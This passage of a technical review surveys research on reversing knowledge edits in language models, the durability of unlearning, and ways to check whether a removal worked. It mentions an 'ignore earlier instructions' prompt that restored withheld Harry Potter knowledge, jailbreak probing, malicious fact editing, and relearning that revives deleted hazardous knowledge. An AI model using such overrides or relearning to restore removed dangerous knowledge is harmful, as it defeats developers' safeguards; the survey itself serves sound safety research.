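Dropping components can bring back an old answer only if the rest of the model still contains it. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) give evidence in *One Mask to Rule Them All* that it often does. They trained a mask, a grid of ones and zeros that switches off selected weights in the edited matrix, to undo 3,000 edits, then applied it to 1,700 edits not used in training. For ROME edits on GPT2-XL, switching off 10% of the matrix made the original answer more probable than the new one in 82% of these 1,700 cases. The figure was 79% on Llama 3.2 3B and 68% on Qwen2.5 7B, where the mask switched off 15%.

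Holmov and colleagues explain this through attention, the part of each layer that lets the model draw on earlier words. An edit puts an unusually strong signal into the model, and later layers attend to it too much, so it overrides the old fact without erasing it. The mask removes most of that excess attention. When they applied the mask before editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that edits need this mechanism, but more than a third of the edits still worked, so it can't be essential to all of them.

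The mask wouldn't help the company, because training it requires the original model. But the finding suggests that undoing only some edits would be difficult. If very different edits rely on the same weights, removing them all should be easier than removing one and leaving the rest.

### Reversing some edits and keeping others

An edited model may contain useful corrections as well as false statements, and dropping the largest components removes both. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a more selective method, which starts from a list of edited facts to reverse and changes parts of the large components instead of deleting them.

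1. The software separates the largest components of the edited matrix (256 for GPT2-XL, 512 for the bigger models) from the remainder, which it leaves alone.
2. It makes a reference model by deleting all those large components. The reference has lost most of its edits, both good and bad, and stands in for the missing original.
3. It attaches a gate to every entry of the vectors uᵢ and vᵢ in the large components. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the entry, so a gate near 0 almost removes it. All the gates start at 0.9.
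4. It trains the gates, then rebuilds the matrix from the gated components and the untouched remainder.

After applying the gates, the software stretches each vector back to its earlier length. For example, if a gate removes the 4 from the vector (3, 4), which has length 5, the software stretches the resulting (3, 0) to (5, 0). This keeps the component at full strength for other facts that depend on the remaining entries. Without this step, GPT2-XL kept 61% of the other edits' answers instead of 74%.

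Training minimises the sum of two loss terms:

L = λ_ref L_ref + λ_int L_int

L_ref is the KL divergence between the reference model's answers and the gated model's answers on the facts to be reversed. L_int penalises any change the gates make to the layer's output at tokens other than the subject's last token. ROME makes its edit at that token, so a change anywhere else is more likely to damage something. The two λs weight these terms. In a test with ROME edits on Llama 3, no edits were reversed when L_ref was left out. When L_int was left out, the share of other edits that kept their answers fell from 84% to 30%.

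Neither term covers the edits that should stay, because the software has no information about which edits those are. They survive only if they depend on different entries from the edits being reversed.

### How well the edits separate

In the main test, Jiang and colleagues made 100 edits and reversed 50 of them. They measured how often the model's next token matched the original model's for the reversed facts, and the edited model's for the other 50. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B on CounterFact, a standard set of false facts for testing edits, and the results of a harder test in which they reversed 50 edits out of 1,000. SimIE is a version of ROME that adjusts each new edit to allow for earlier ones.

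| Editing method | Reversed facts, 100 edits | Kept facts, 100 edits | Reversed facts, 1,000 edits | Kept facts, 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 76% | 84% | not tested | not tested |
| SimIE | 74% | 80% | 81% | 63% |
| MEMIT | 59% | 55% | 30% | 28% |
| AlphaEdit | 50% | 57% | 55% | 44% |

With 100 ROME edits, the selective method separates the edits far better than global removal does, since the reference model kept only 31% of the other edits' answers. The reference model gave the original answer for 79% of the reversed facts, so the selective method's 76% is close to the best it could do with that target. For MEMIT, the reference model gave the original answer for only 61%. A better substitute for the original model would therefore probably help more than better gates. The figures are rough because each is an average of two runs. The spread Jiang and colleagues report for the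 76% implies scores of 68% and 84%.

They also tried the simpler approach of using AlphaEdit to edit the unwanted facts back to the reference model's answers. On CounterFact, this did less damage to the other edits than the gates did, with every model and editing method. With ROME edits on Llama 3, it reversed the same 76% of the chosen facts and kept 91% of the other edits' answers. The gates usually did better on ZsRE, another set of facts. With ROME edits on GPT2-XL, for example, they kept 77% of the other edits' answers, compared with 47% for re-editing, and both approaches reversed nearly all the chosen facts. It would be worth trying both on a real edited model.

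MEMIT and AlphaEdit spread each edit across several layers, so the part in any one layer stands out less from the layer's ordinary contents and is harder to isolate. The software also trains the gates one layer at a time, from the highest edited layer down, so it can't adjust all the parts of an edit together. The worst case in the 100-edit tests was GPT-J with MEMIT edits on CounterFact. Before the method was applied, the edited model already matched the original on 35% of the facts to be reversed. The method raised this only to 40% and changed 42% of the other edits' answers.

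Reversing many edits at once is harder because each edit requires shrinking different entries, and an entry that is unimportant to one edit may be important to another. When Jiang and colleagues reversed a single ROME edit on Llama 3 instead of 50, the average KL divergence on the kept facts fell from 0.239 to 0.030. For MEMIT, it fell from 1.634 to 0.259. But reversing MEMIT edits one at a time on GPT-J hardly helped, so the main obstacle there seems to be that MEMIT spreads each edit over several layers.

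With 1,000 edits, many more edits have to share the same components. Reversing 50 AlphaEdit edits on Llama 3 changed the answers to about 535 of the other 950. Such a reversal would rarely be worthwhile unless the 50 edits were dangerous. Reversal worked better on GPT2-XL, with 80% agreement on the reversed facts and 76% on the kept ones. Reversing MEMIT edits on Llama 3 failed almost completely in this test, and on ZsRE only 2% of the reversed facts matched the original. Re-editing also failed there because it left the unwanted edits in place.

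### Testing with the editor's own wording

The software trains the gates on reworded questions, since the company wouldn't know the exact prompts the uploader used. Jiang and colleagues therefore also tested the repaired models on the original editing prompts. For ROME edits on Llama 3, agreement with the original model on CounterFact was 46% for the editing prompts and 76% for the reworded questions. On ZsRE, the figures were 56% and 73%.

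On CounterFact, the model gave the original next token for 76% of the reworded questions after the reversal, but for only 46% of the original prompts. Most of this gap existed before the reversal. The edited model gave the original token for 28% of the reworded questions, because those edits had never taken hold there, and for none of the original prompts. The method therefore gained 48 points on the reworded questions and 46 on the original prompts, so the gap need not mean that it had mostly learned to handle particular wordings. The 46% is the better guide to how many edits are really gone, because every edit had worked on the original prompts, and it means that more than half of the facts were not restored on those prompts.

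Part of this result depends on small random changes that the software adds to the subject's vector during training, so that the gates don't fit one wording too closely. Without these changes, the repaired models were further from the original on the editing prompts. Gating only the uᵢ or only the vᵢ vectors also generalised badly. On Llama 3, these versions matched the original on 1% and 12% of the CounterFact editing prompts, respectively.

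### Finding out which facts were edited

Selective reversal needs a list of edited facts, and Jiang and colleagues assume one already exists. They did not test what happens if the list is wrong. An edit missing from the list may well stay in the model.

EditScope, a method from Youssef and colleagues, can supply part of the list from the weights alone. They made 600 practice edits and, for each one, put the edited matrix into the model and gave it the same five meaningless tokens. They then trained the other weights in that layer until the model produced the edit's new answer. On ROME edits it had not seen, the trained model produced the new answer 99% of the time for GPT2-XL, 96% for Llama 3 and 91% for Qwen2.5. It was right at least 87% of the time on kinds of fact that were missing from the training. On AlphaEdit edits, it was right less than 3% of the time.

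The practice edits all started from the clean matrix, but the company would have to make its own practice edits on top of the unknown edit, which might work less well. EditScope gives only the new answer, such as "krypton", not the question. A separate classifier predicts the kind of fact from the edited matrix. With 30 kinds to choose from, it was right 65% of the time for GPT2-XL but 27% for Llama 3. Guessing would be right about 4% of the time. Neither tool identifies the subject, so the company would still have to find out whose discovery the edit had changed to krypton.

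If the company already suspects certain facts, it can test them one by one. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) trains a classifier to recognise edited facts from the model's internal vectors or from its output probabilities, which tend to be unusually high for edited facts. But *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) found that such classifiers need training for each editing method and work poorly on others. They also detect only whether a fact was edited, so someone would have to check each edited fact against an outside source before deciding whether to reverse the edit.

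## Whether unlearning can be reversed, and why it often should not be

Old answers that remain in the weights are helpful when someone has tampered with a model's facts, but they are a problem after unlearning. A developer who removes a patient's records or information about dangerous viruses from a model wants them permanently gone. If brief further training restores the information, the unlearning has failed, even if the model seemed to have lost it beforehand.

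A developer may have good reason to reverse unlearning. A deletion request may name the wrong one of two people with the same name, or a court may overturn the order that required the deletion. Unlearning can also damage abilities that the developer meant to keep. The surest remedy is to restore a checkpoint saved before the unlearning, but that file still contains whatever the developer had to delete. One compromise is to restrict access to the checkpoint for a fixed period, long enough to test the new model and hear objections, and then destroy it.

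*"Forgetting" in Machine Learning and Beyond* (2024), a survey, distinguishes recoverable forgetting, which leaves a way to restore the knowledge, from irrecoverable forgetting, which deletes it. Developers usually want the irrecoverable kind, but most unlearning methods have turned out to leave the knowledge recoverable.

### How the main methods work

Most methods train the finished model further on the forget set, and usually on the retain set as well.

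Gradient ascent raises the model's error on the forget set. Because the error has no upper limit, this can soon damage the whole model. Developers therefore often add a term for the retain set, so that the software minimises

L = −L_forget + λ L_retain

where each L on the right is the model's error on that set and λ sets how much the retain set counts.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the forget-set text as an answer to avoid, penalising the model for giving it a high probability relative to the original model. The training updates shrink as that probability falls, so NPO usually does less damage than gradient ascent. *RESTOR* found that NPO was also better at restoring correct facts that false training data had displaced.

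The random-label method replaces the correct next tokens in the forget set with random ones and then trains the model normally, which makes its predictions on that text close to random guesses.

At chosen layers of a model, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the internal vectors for forget-set text towards a random direction and keeps those for retain-set text close to their original values.

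*K-Bench* (2026) also describes methods that leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the model runs, for example by altering the input or the internal vectors. These methods preserve general ability but may only hide the knowledge.

### Relearning after one request and after a hundred

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of whether unlearning can be reversed. Of its two main models, Yi-6B, an open model with 6 billion weights, had to unlearn computer code and abstracts of scientific papers, and Qwen2.5 7B had to unlearn mathematics problems. After each unlearning run, the researchers tested relearning by training the model on only as much text as it had been asked to forget, so that the test could not turn into full retraining. The text came from the forget set, the retain set or an unrelated source.

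Yi-6B initially predicted forget-set text with 78.9% accuracy. A single unlearning request lowered this accuracy with all six methods tested, and fine-tuning once on the forget set restored it to near its original level. With random labels, accuracy returned to about 77%, but it had fallen by less than 5 points, so there was little to restore.

Real deletion requests arrive one after another, so Xu and colleagues also made 100 in a row. The table shows accuracy on Yi-6B after unlearning with small steps and with steps six times as large. The relearning text here was the whole forget set. Before unlearning, the model scored 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set. (The RMU figures come from a separate comparison, also with repeated requests.)

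| Method and step size | Forget set, unlearned | Forget set, relearned | Retain set, unlearned | Retain set, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, small | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| Gradient ascent, large | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| NPO, small | 50–51% | 82.7% | 52.3% | 65.5% |
| NPO, large | 37.8% | 57.0% | 37.9% | 45.6% |
| Random labels, small | 0.1% | 80.8% | 0.4% | 65.3% |
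| Random labels, large | 0.0% | 4.3% | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| RMU, small | 22.1% | 78.5% | 38.5% | 63.8% |
| RMU, large | 2.3% | 45.5% | 5.1% | 56.8% |

When unlearning used small steps, relearning reversed it almost completely. With large steps, gradient ascent and random labels damaged the model beyond repair. A very low score after unlearning is therefore weak evidence of whether the model can recover. Random labels lowered the forget-set score to 0.1% with small steps and 0.0% with large ones, and it took the relearning test to show that only the first model could recover.

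The point at which relearning stops working depends on the model and the material. Before unlearning, Qwen2.5 scored 80.1% on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Six unlearning requests with the same small steps reduced its score to zero, and relearning brought it back to 77.8%. After 100 requests, relearning recovered none of the lost performance.

The model may have learned some of the forget set afresh in this test, but its scores on other tasks make it unlikely that fresh learning explains the whole result. Yi-6B scored 39.6% on GSM8K originally, zero after 100 requests of gradient ascent with small steps, and 39.9% after relearning. The relearning text was abstracts and code, and a short training session on those could hardly have taught the model to solve word problems from scratch.

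Relearning on other text also worked. In a further run, gradient ascent reduced accuracy on the forget set to zero. Retraining on the forget set brought it back to 79.2%, and retraining on the same amount of unrelated text brought it back to 65.7%. The ability was therefore still largely there, but the forget set restored it much more efficiently. With a tenth as much text, the forget set still brought accuracy to 67.3%, whereas unrelated text had almost no effect.

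Rewording the inputs, adding examples and using a known jailbreak (a prompt meant to bypass a model's safeguards) all left this model's accuracy at 0.03% or below. A developer who tested the model only by prompting it would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

### What relearning restores

Reversing unlearning can mean restoring the ability or restoring the earlier weights. Relearning through fine-tuning restores the ability but not the weights. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this fine-tuning effectively produces a new model.

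The accuracy figures support this, since several relearned models did better on the forget set than the original. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning followed by relearning may improve a model's internal representations. A simpler explanation is that relearning trained the models once more on the text used to test them. Other abilities did not always return in full. After unlearning by gradient ascent with small steps, and then relearning, Yi-6B scored 70.2% on a common-sense test, down from 73.1%.

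This difference favours an attacker over the developer. The attacker needs only the deleted ability, and relearning can easily restore an approximate version, which may be good enough. A developer who wants to undo a mistaken deletion wants the exact old model back, which relearning can't provide. Recovering it requires a checkpoint or the records needed to replay the training.

### Measuring the change inside the model

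Xu and colleagues also compared the vectors inside each model before unlearning, after it and after relearning. They used four measures:

- PCA similarity finds the direction in which a layer's vectors vary most and checks whether it still points the same way.
- PCA shift measures how far the layer's average vector has moved along its two main directions.
- Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares which inputs the layer represents as similar to one another. A score of 1 means that the pattern is unchanged.
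- Fisher information estimates how strongly each weight affects the model's predictions.

The mean PCA distance summarises the shift in one number. If a layer's average moves from (0, 2) to (3, 6) on the plane of its two main directions, the distance is 5, and the software averages this over all layers. After 100 unlearning requests using gradient ascent with small steps, Yi-6B's distance from the original was 11.5, and relearning reduced it to 1.4. With large steps, the distance was 133.2, and it was still 104.6 after relearning.

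A developer could therefore use the distance to identify a model that is beyond repair before trying to retrain it. But the scale differs between models. Qwen3 14B had a distance of 40.4 after gradient ascent and still recovered to 77.0% on the forget set, while the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B had a distance of 33.9 and recovered to only 0.2%. No single threshold would classify both models correctly, so a developer would have to calibrate the measure with relearning tests on its own model.

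### Four kinds of forgetting

Xu and colleagues classify the results by whether relearning restores performance on the forget set and whether unlearning harms performance on the retain set. They call forgetting "catastrophic" when performance on both sets drops sharply.

| | Retain set largely unharmed | Retain set collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Relearning restores the forget set | Reversible, non-catastrophic. Example: a single request | Reversible, catastrophic. Example: 100 requests of gradient ascent with small steps |
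| Relearning does not restore it | Irreversible, non-catastrophic. The goal, which no method reached in the main experiments | Irreversible, catastrophic. Example: 100 requests of gradient ascent with large steps |

The boundaries are loose, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that precise thresholds are hard to set. Their definition of the goal is also too strict. A model that had never seen the forget set would improve if trained on it, so a model that couldn't learn it at all would probably be damaged. A fairer goal is for the unlearned model to relearn the knowledge no faster than a model that never had it would learn it.

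Extra experiments did produce an apparent case of irreversible, targeted forgetting. They combined gradient ascent and a retain-set term with WAGLE, which updates only the most influential weights. After 50 requests, Yi-6B's accuracy was 37.8% on the forget set and 55.9% on the retain set. Relearning on half as much retain-set text raised the forget-set score only to 46.9%. In another run, an equal amount of unrelated text raised it from 27.8% to 31.5%. Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B also recovered only a few points after relearning on unrelated text.

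These results suggest that ordinary fine-tuning for some other purpose would not easily revive the knowledge. They don't show that the knowledge is gone, because none of these models was tested for relearning on the forget set itself. In the main experiments, training on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance. Unlearning also lowered performance on the retain set, by 10 points in the first run and 14 in the second.

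### Facts that nobody retaught

Deeb and Roger (2024) had already found a way to avoid reteaching the facts used in the test. Their paper, *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, starts with a strict definition of removal. If unlearning has removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, the weights should not be predictably different from what they would have been had the true year been 1949.

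To test for this, they collected facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn them all, separately trying gradient ascent with a retain-set term, RMU, and training on wrong answers. They then retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. If it could recall the rest, it must still have had them. For knowledge from pretraining, the retrained models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining.

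The results were different for invented birthdays, which the model had learned in fine-tuning. For two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, not far above what guessing would give on four-option questions. With RMU, it was still high. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially and so is easier to undo, but they tested only one set of such facts. If they are right, tests like TOFU, which first teach a model about invented authors and then remove that knowledge, make unlearning look more durable than it would be for knowledge from pretraining.

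Their own test can also miss hidden knowledge. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not reveal the others.

### Training a fresh model to imitate the unlearned one

An unlearned model can behave as it should and still relearn quickly. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* with small models of 100 million weights. They trained one model on English and Korean text and a reference model on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate the reference model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically. In a relearning test, the bilingual model still regained Korean much faster than the reference model learned it. By the standards used for other changes, the bilingual model had achieved behavioural restoration on the text tested, but a trace of Korean remained in its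 weights.

Another model, which started with random weights and was trained to imitate the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the reference model. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, passes on what the first model does. Here it did not pass on the abilities that the first model had but no longer showed.

Developers normally have no perfect reference model to imitate, so Lee and colleagues distilled models that had gone through ordinary unlearning. This also made relearning much slower, although the result depended on how good the unlearning was. In a test where models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, accuracy on the retained skills was only 62% after RMU, compared with 80% after MaxEnt. The distilled RMU model also performed worse than the distilled MaxEnt model.

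Training a fresh model is expensive, so their method UNDO starts from a partly damaged copy of the unlearned model:

θ_new = (1 − α)θ + αβN

Here θ is a weight in the unlearned model, N is random noise, α sets how much of the old weight to discard, and β sets the size of the noise. If α is 0.6, β is 0.1 and N is 0.2, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.212. The software then trains the damaged copy to imitate the undamaged one. A larger α slows relearning but also makes this repair take longer.

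At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% as much compute and needing labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. Performance fell more on a real model, Google's Gemma 2 2B, which scored 4.88% lower on average on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The researchers think this is because they repaired that model with text equal to only 0.015% of its original training data. A company that already distils its large models into smaller ones could add unlearning beforehand with little extra compute.

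*DUET* (2026) also uses distillation, but its teacher is an ordinary model with an added instruction to withhold knowledge about Harry Potter. The instruction reduced the teacher's score on Harry Potter questions from 40.0 to 4.5, but a prompt telling it to ignore earlier instructions brought the score back to 37.6. The same prompt raised the distilled model's score only from 6.0 to 7.3, though the test did not include relearning.

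Other recent methods slow recovery without preventing it. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) compares methods fairly by starting them all at about 40% accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge. Under strong attempts at recovery, the knowledge generally returned more slowly with the paper's own method, LOCUS, than with the others, but it did return, so the paper claims only "increased resistance to recovery". *FG-OrIU* (2026), which studies classification models, reports that earlier methods let forgotten categories recover to between 15% and 70% of their original performance, and that its own method makes recovery infeasible. But its test retrained only the last layer, and someone with the weights could retrain the other layers too.

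### Leaving the knowledge out before training

A developer who has not yet trained the model can filter the training data instead. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens. The token-filtered model with 1.8 billion weights predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. The document-filtered model of the same size did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. Both filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams.

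The same researchers then measured how much medical text each model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one. The token-filtered model needed 13 times as much as a model treated with RMU, even though the RMU model had started out much worse at predicting medical text. The document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much as the RMU model, so the filtering method matters a great deal.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The filtering took less than 1% of the training compute and did no visible harm to other abilities. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the post-training safeguards tested for comparison. Fine-tuning on unrelated text also quickly weakened those safeguards but left the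 filtered models unchanged. This matters for published models because many users fine-tune them for harmless reasons.

Further training can still teach a filtered model what it missed. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning could restore the lost performance of filtered protein models with modest resources. Filtering, like GRAM's removable modules, can't help with a model that already exists. The developer of such a model can replay its training if they kept the necessary log, or unlearn and distil if they didn't.

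### Unlearning stored in an adapter

Some methods put the unlearning into an adapter. *MLUBench* (Li, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes one called LUMoE, for models that handle both images and text. Each batch of deletion requests gets its own LoRA adapter, trained to refuse questions about the people, films or other subjects in that batch. A separate AI model identifies the subject of each question. If the subject is on a deletion list, the software switches on the matching adapter. Otherwise the original model answers.

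LUMoE's adapters avoid the damage that builds up when a developer keeps altering the same weights. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o rated refusals to answer questions about the deleted subjects on a scale from 0 to 2. With repeated gradient ascent on the model itself, the score for the first batch fell from 0.38 to 0.01 as later batches followed. Each adapter is also easy to withdraw separately, which would help if a deletion request turned out to be a mistake.

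But the base model still contains all its original knowledge, so anyone who holds the weights can recover it by leaving out the adapter, without any relearning. The score also measures how well the model refuses, not whether the knowledge is gone. Even on the developer's own servers, the software sends a question to the original model if the separate model can't identify the subject. An unclear photograph of someone whose information was supposed to be deleted could therefore reach a model that can still identify them.

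*UnHype* (Wójcik, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) generates a new adapter for each prompt given to an image model. If the model is meant to unlearn cats, a request for a cat produces an adapter that steers it towards another picture, such as a forest. A request for a dog produces an adapter close to zero, which changes almost nothing. Unlearning cats this way does less damage to related subjects, but the original image model can still draw cats if someone runs it without the adapter.

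Merging an unlearning adapter, like merging any other safeguard, would stop people from simply leaving it out. But as Wójcik and colleagues note, a merged adapter affects every request, so it can suppress related subjects that the developer wanted to keep. The merged model would still need the same relearning tests as any other unlearned model.

An unlearning adapter is therefore most useful as a stopgap on a developer's own servers. The developer could activate the adapter the day a deletion request arrives and remove it if the request proves mistaken. If the request is valid, the developer should leave the data out of the next model it trains and keep using the adapter until that model replaces the old one.

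## Checking a removal and finding what it leaves behind

After removing a change, a developer still has to check whether it is gone. A file identical to the reference file is the strongest evidence, but often no reference file exists. Of the other checks, comparing the models' answers takes the least effort and is the weakest. Examining their internal vectors is stronger, and a relearning test is usually the strongest.

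### Comparing files

If the restored weights have the same content hash as the reference file, the two files are identical. The developer can store the hash instead of the reference file. A SHA-256 hash, a common kind, takes up 32 bytes and fits in the change's register entry. If training will continue, the optimizer state has to match as well, so Abdullah X hashed both the weights and the optimizer state.

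A hash mismatch proves less than a match, because saving the same weights in a different format changes the hash, and two models with different weights can behave alike.

Even a match doesn't guarantee that users get the old behaviour, because a model's answers also depend on the software that runs it. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* describes a faulty update to that software in August 2025, which made some of Claude Opus 4.1's answers worse for 56.5 hours before Anthropic went back to the earlier version. One of the three Claude Code faults of 2026 was similar. Anthropic wanted the program to discard Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour's break, but a bug made it do so again at every later step, and Claude seemed forgetful. The bug got past code reviews and automated tests, and engineers needed more than a week to find it. A hash of the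 weights would not have revealed either fault, so a developer should also record the software version, the settings and the system prompt (the standing instructions that a company puts before every conversation).

### Agreement and KL divergence

Next-token agreement is the share of prompts on which the restored model and the reference model have the same most probable next token. KL divergence takes the other probabilities into account too. If the reference model gives token i the probability pᵢ and the restored model gives it qᵢ, the divergence for that prompt is

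D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

and the developer averages it over all the prompts. Here are three invented prompts, each with two likely next tokens, A and B. The third percentage covers all other tokens, which the calculation treats as one.

| Prompt | Reference model (A, B, other) | Restored model (A, B, other) | Same first choice? | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70%, 20%, 10% | 60%, 30%, 10% | Yes | 0.027 |
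| 2 | 70%, 20%, 10% | 40%, 35%, 25% | Yes | 0.188 |
| 3 | 45%, 44%, 11% | 44%, 45%, 11% | No | 0.0002 |

For the first prompt, the sum is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1), or 0.108 − 0.081 + 0 = 0.027. Agreement is two out of three, and the average divergence is 0.072. The only disagreement is harmless, since two almost equally likely tokens swapped places. The problem is the second prompt, where the restored model has become much less certain of its answer, which agreement doesn't measure.

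One method can score better on agreement and another on divergence. Jiang and colleagues compared two ways of reversing ROME edits on Llama 3, using the ZsRE facts. Their gated model agreed with the original on 73% of the reversed facts and the re-edited model on 61%, but the re-edited model had the lower divergence, 0.303 against 0.487. Agreement matters more if users always get the most probable answer, and divergence if the software picks answers at random according to their probabilities.

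Part of a change can remain even when the divergence is low. Suppose the reference model gives the right answer a probability of 95% and a false answer introduced by an edit 0.01%, while the restored model gives them 90% and 5%. The divergence is only about 0.05, but the false answer is 500 times as likely as in the reference model, and sampling from the restored model would produce it about once in twenty attempts. The developer should therefore measure the probability of the removed answer directly.

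Both measures also depend on which prompts the developer tries. If 300 random prompts show no sign of the change, it could still affect up to about 1% of similar prompts (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Such a test could easily miss a change that takes effect only after a rare phrase.

### Choosing prompts and testing other abilities

The test should include both the prompts that engineers used to make the change and reworded versions of them. Some of Jiang and colleagues' reversals looked much more successful on the reworded prompts than on the original ones.

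Removal can also damage unrelated abilities, so developers run standard tests of subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge before and after it. Equal scores are weak evidence that these abilities are unchanged, because a model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly both times may have lost ten right answers and gained ten others. The developer would notice this only by comparing the answers one by one.

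Accuracy can also be misleading when a developer restores only some of the weights. *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention* (2026) tested this on fine-tuned versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Returning one type of component to its pretrained weights could lower accuracy only slightly, even when that component's updates alone were enough to keep much of the improvement. Different components had learned to correct some of the same mistakes, so each could partly make up for the loss of another. A developer who restores only the layers that seem to contain a change may therefore leave the ability in place.

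### Restored outputs and altered weights

A model can return to its old behaviour while the change stays almost untouched in its weights. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, showed this with five models of 3 to 14 billion weights. In one experiment, they made the models' answers shorter. They first found a direction d in the models' internal vectors that distinguishes requests for brief answers from requests for long ones. Then they strengthened that direction in the weight matrices:

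W′ = W + a(ddᵀW)

The number a sets the strength. After this edit, they fine-tuned every weight on a general set of questions and answers, which contained little that directly encouraged longer answers.

SOLAR, a model with 10.7 billion weights, wrote summaries that averaged 126.5 tokens before the edit, 72.1 after it and 128.2 after the fine-tuning. Going by length alone, the fine-tuning had removed the edit. In the smallest Llama model the edit survived completely, and summaries averaged 53.2 tokens both before and after the fine-tuning.

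Glass and colleagues measured how strongly the weight matrices write in the direction d. Fine-tuning undid an average of 0.4% of the edit's change to this strength, across this experiment and a second one in which the edit made models refuse fewer requests. For example, if the edit raised the strength from 10 to 15, undoing 0.4% of that change would lower it to 14.98. In the second experiment, fine-tuning on the general questions reversed 69% of the edit's effect on behaviour. Glass and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works around the edit instead of erasing it.

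A developer who trains a model back to its old behaviour may therefore end up with two changes that cancel each other on the inputs tested. Later training could disturb the second change and expose the first again. Glass and colleagues recommend retesting an edited model after any further training, which also makes sense for a model repaired by fine-tuning.

### Traces in the activations

A model's activations, the vectors it computes while processing text, can reveal a change that its answers don't. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models, each fine-tuned on a narrow subject or behavior. Twenty had been trained on false facts, six gave bad advice, six played a game in which they hid a word, and one showed a preference for cats.

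1. They ran each fine-tuned model and its predecessor on the same 10,000 samples of ordinary text, which had nothing to do with the fine-tuning.
2. At a middle layer, they subtracted the predecessor's activations from the fine-tuned model's for each of the first five tokens, and averaged the differences over all the samples.
3. They translated the average difference into words. They also added an enlarged copy of it to the fine-tuned model's activations and read what the model wrote.

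For a model that had learned false facts about baking, the words included "Culinary". When the researchers added the difference and asked the model for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it started writing about cake-baking methods.

An AI agent based on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each model had learned. When it had these results and could ask the models five questions, it identified the general subject in 91% of cases. Without the results, it did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions. It got most of the specific details right in 30% of cases with the results and 1% without them.

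Nobody had tried to remove the changes from any of these models, so the study gives developers a test to run after a removal but doesn't show that traces survive one. If a developer deletes an unmerged adapter from an otherwise untouched model, the difference from the base is exactly zero. A repair by further fine-tuning, like the one in SOLAR, would be a more interesting case to test.

An absence of traces doesn't prove that a change is gone. When Minder and colleagues mixed the training documents with an equal amount of ordinary text, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject of the documents, although the models had still learned the false facts to some extent. Broad training, such as teaching a model to hold conversations, left few or no traces. The readable traces seem to be a form of overfitting, because a model trained on documents about cakes, for example, stays ready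 to talk about cakes whatever the text is about. In two of the three models tested, removing these traces while the model ran improved its predictions on ordinary text.

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared each model's activations before and after unlearning, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The similarity stayed very high through the first two thirds of the layers, with a slightly larger drop for Chinese, and then fell sharply. The researchers conclude that unlearning mainly changes how the model turns its knowledge into words and leaves the knowledge largely intact. That fits the relearning results, but a comparison with a model that never learned the material would be more convincing, because its early layers might also be much the same.

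Activations can also make a model behave like its predecessor without removing the change. *Representational Inertia* (2026) describes feeding an earlier model's activations into the later layers of its fine-tuned successor. The result was fluent text like the earlier model's. The later layers still had their fine-tuned weights and could process the old activations, but they could not bring back the new behaviour. A developer could use this method to suppress a change while the model runs, but the change would remain in the saved weights.

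### Relearning speed

Relearning tests can find what the other checks miss, since brief retraining often revives knowledge that a model seemed to have unlearned. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) found a similar effect for behaviour in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned models to behave in a certain way, reversed the behaviour with further fine-tuning, and then trained the models on the first kind of data again. The behaviour returned faster than the models had originally learned it. This happened with safe answers, broad misbehaviour learned from narrow training, and the positive or negative tone of a text.

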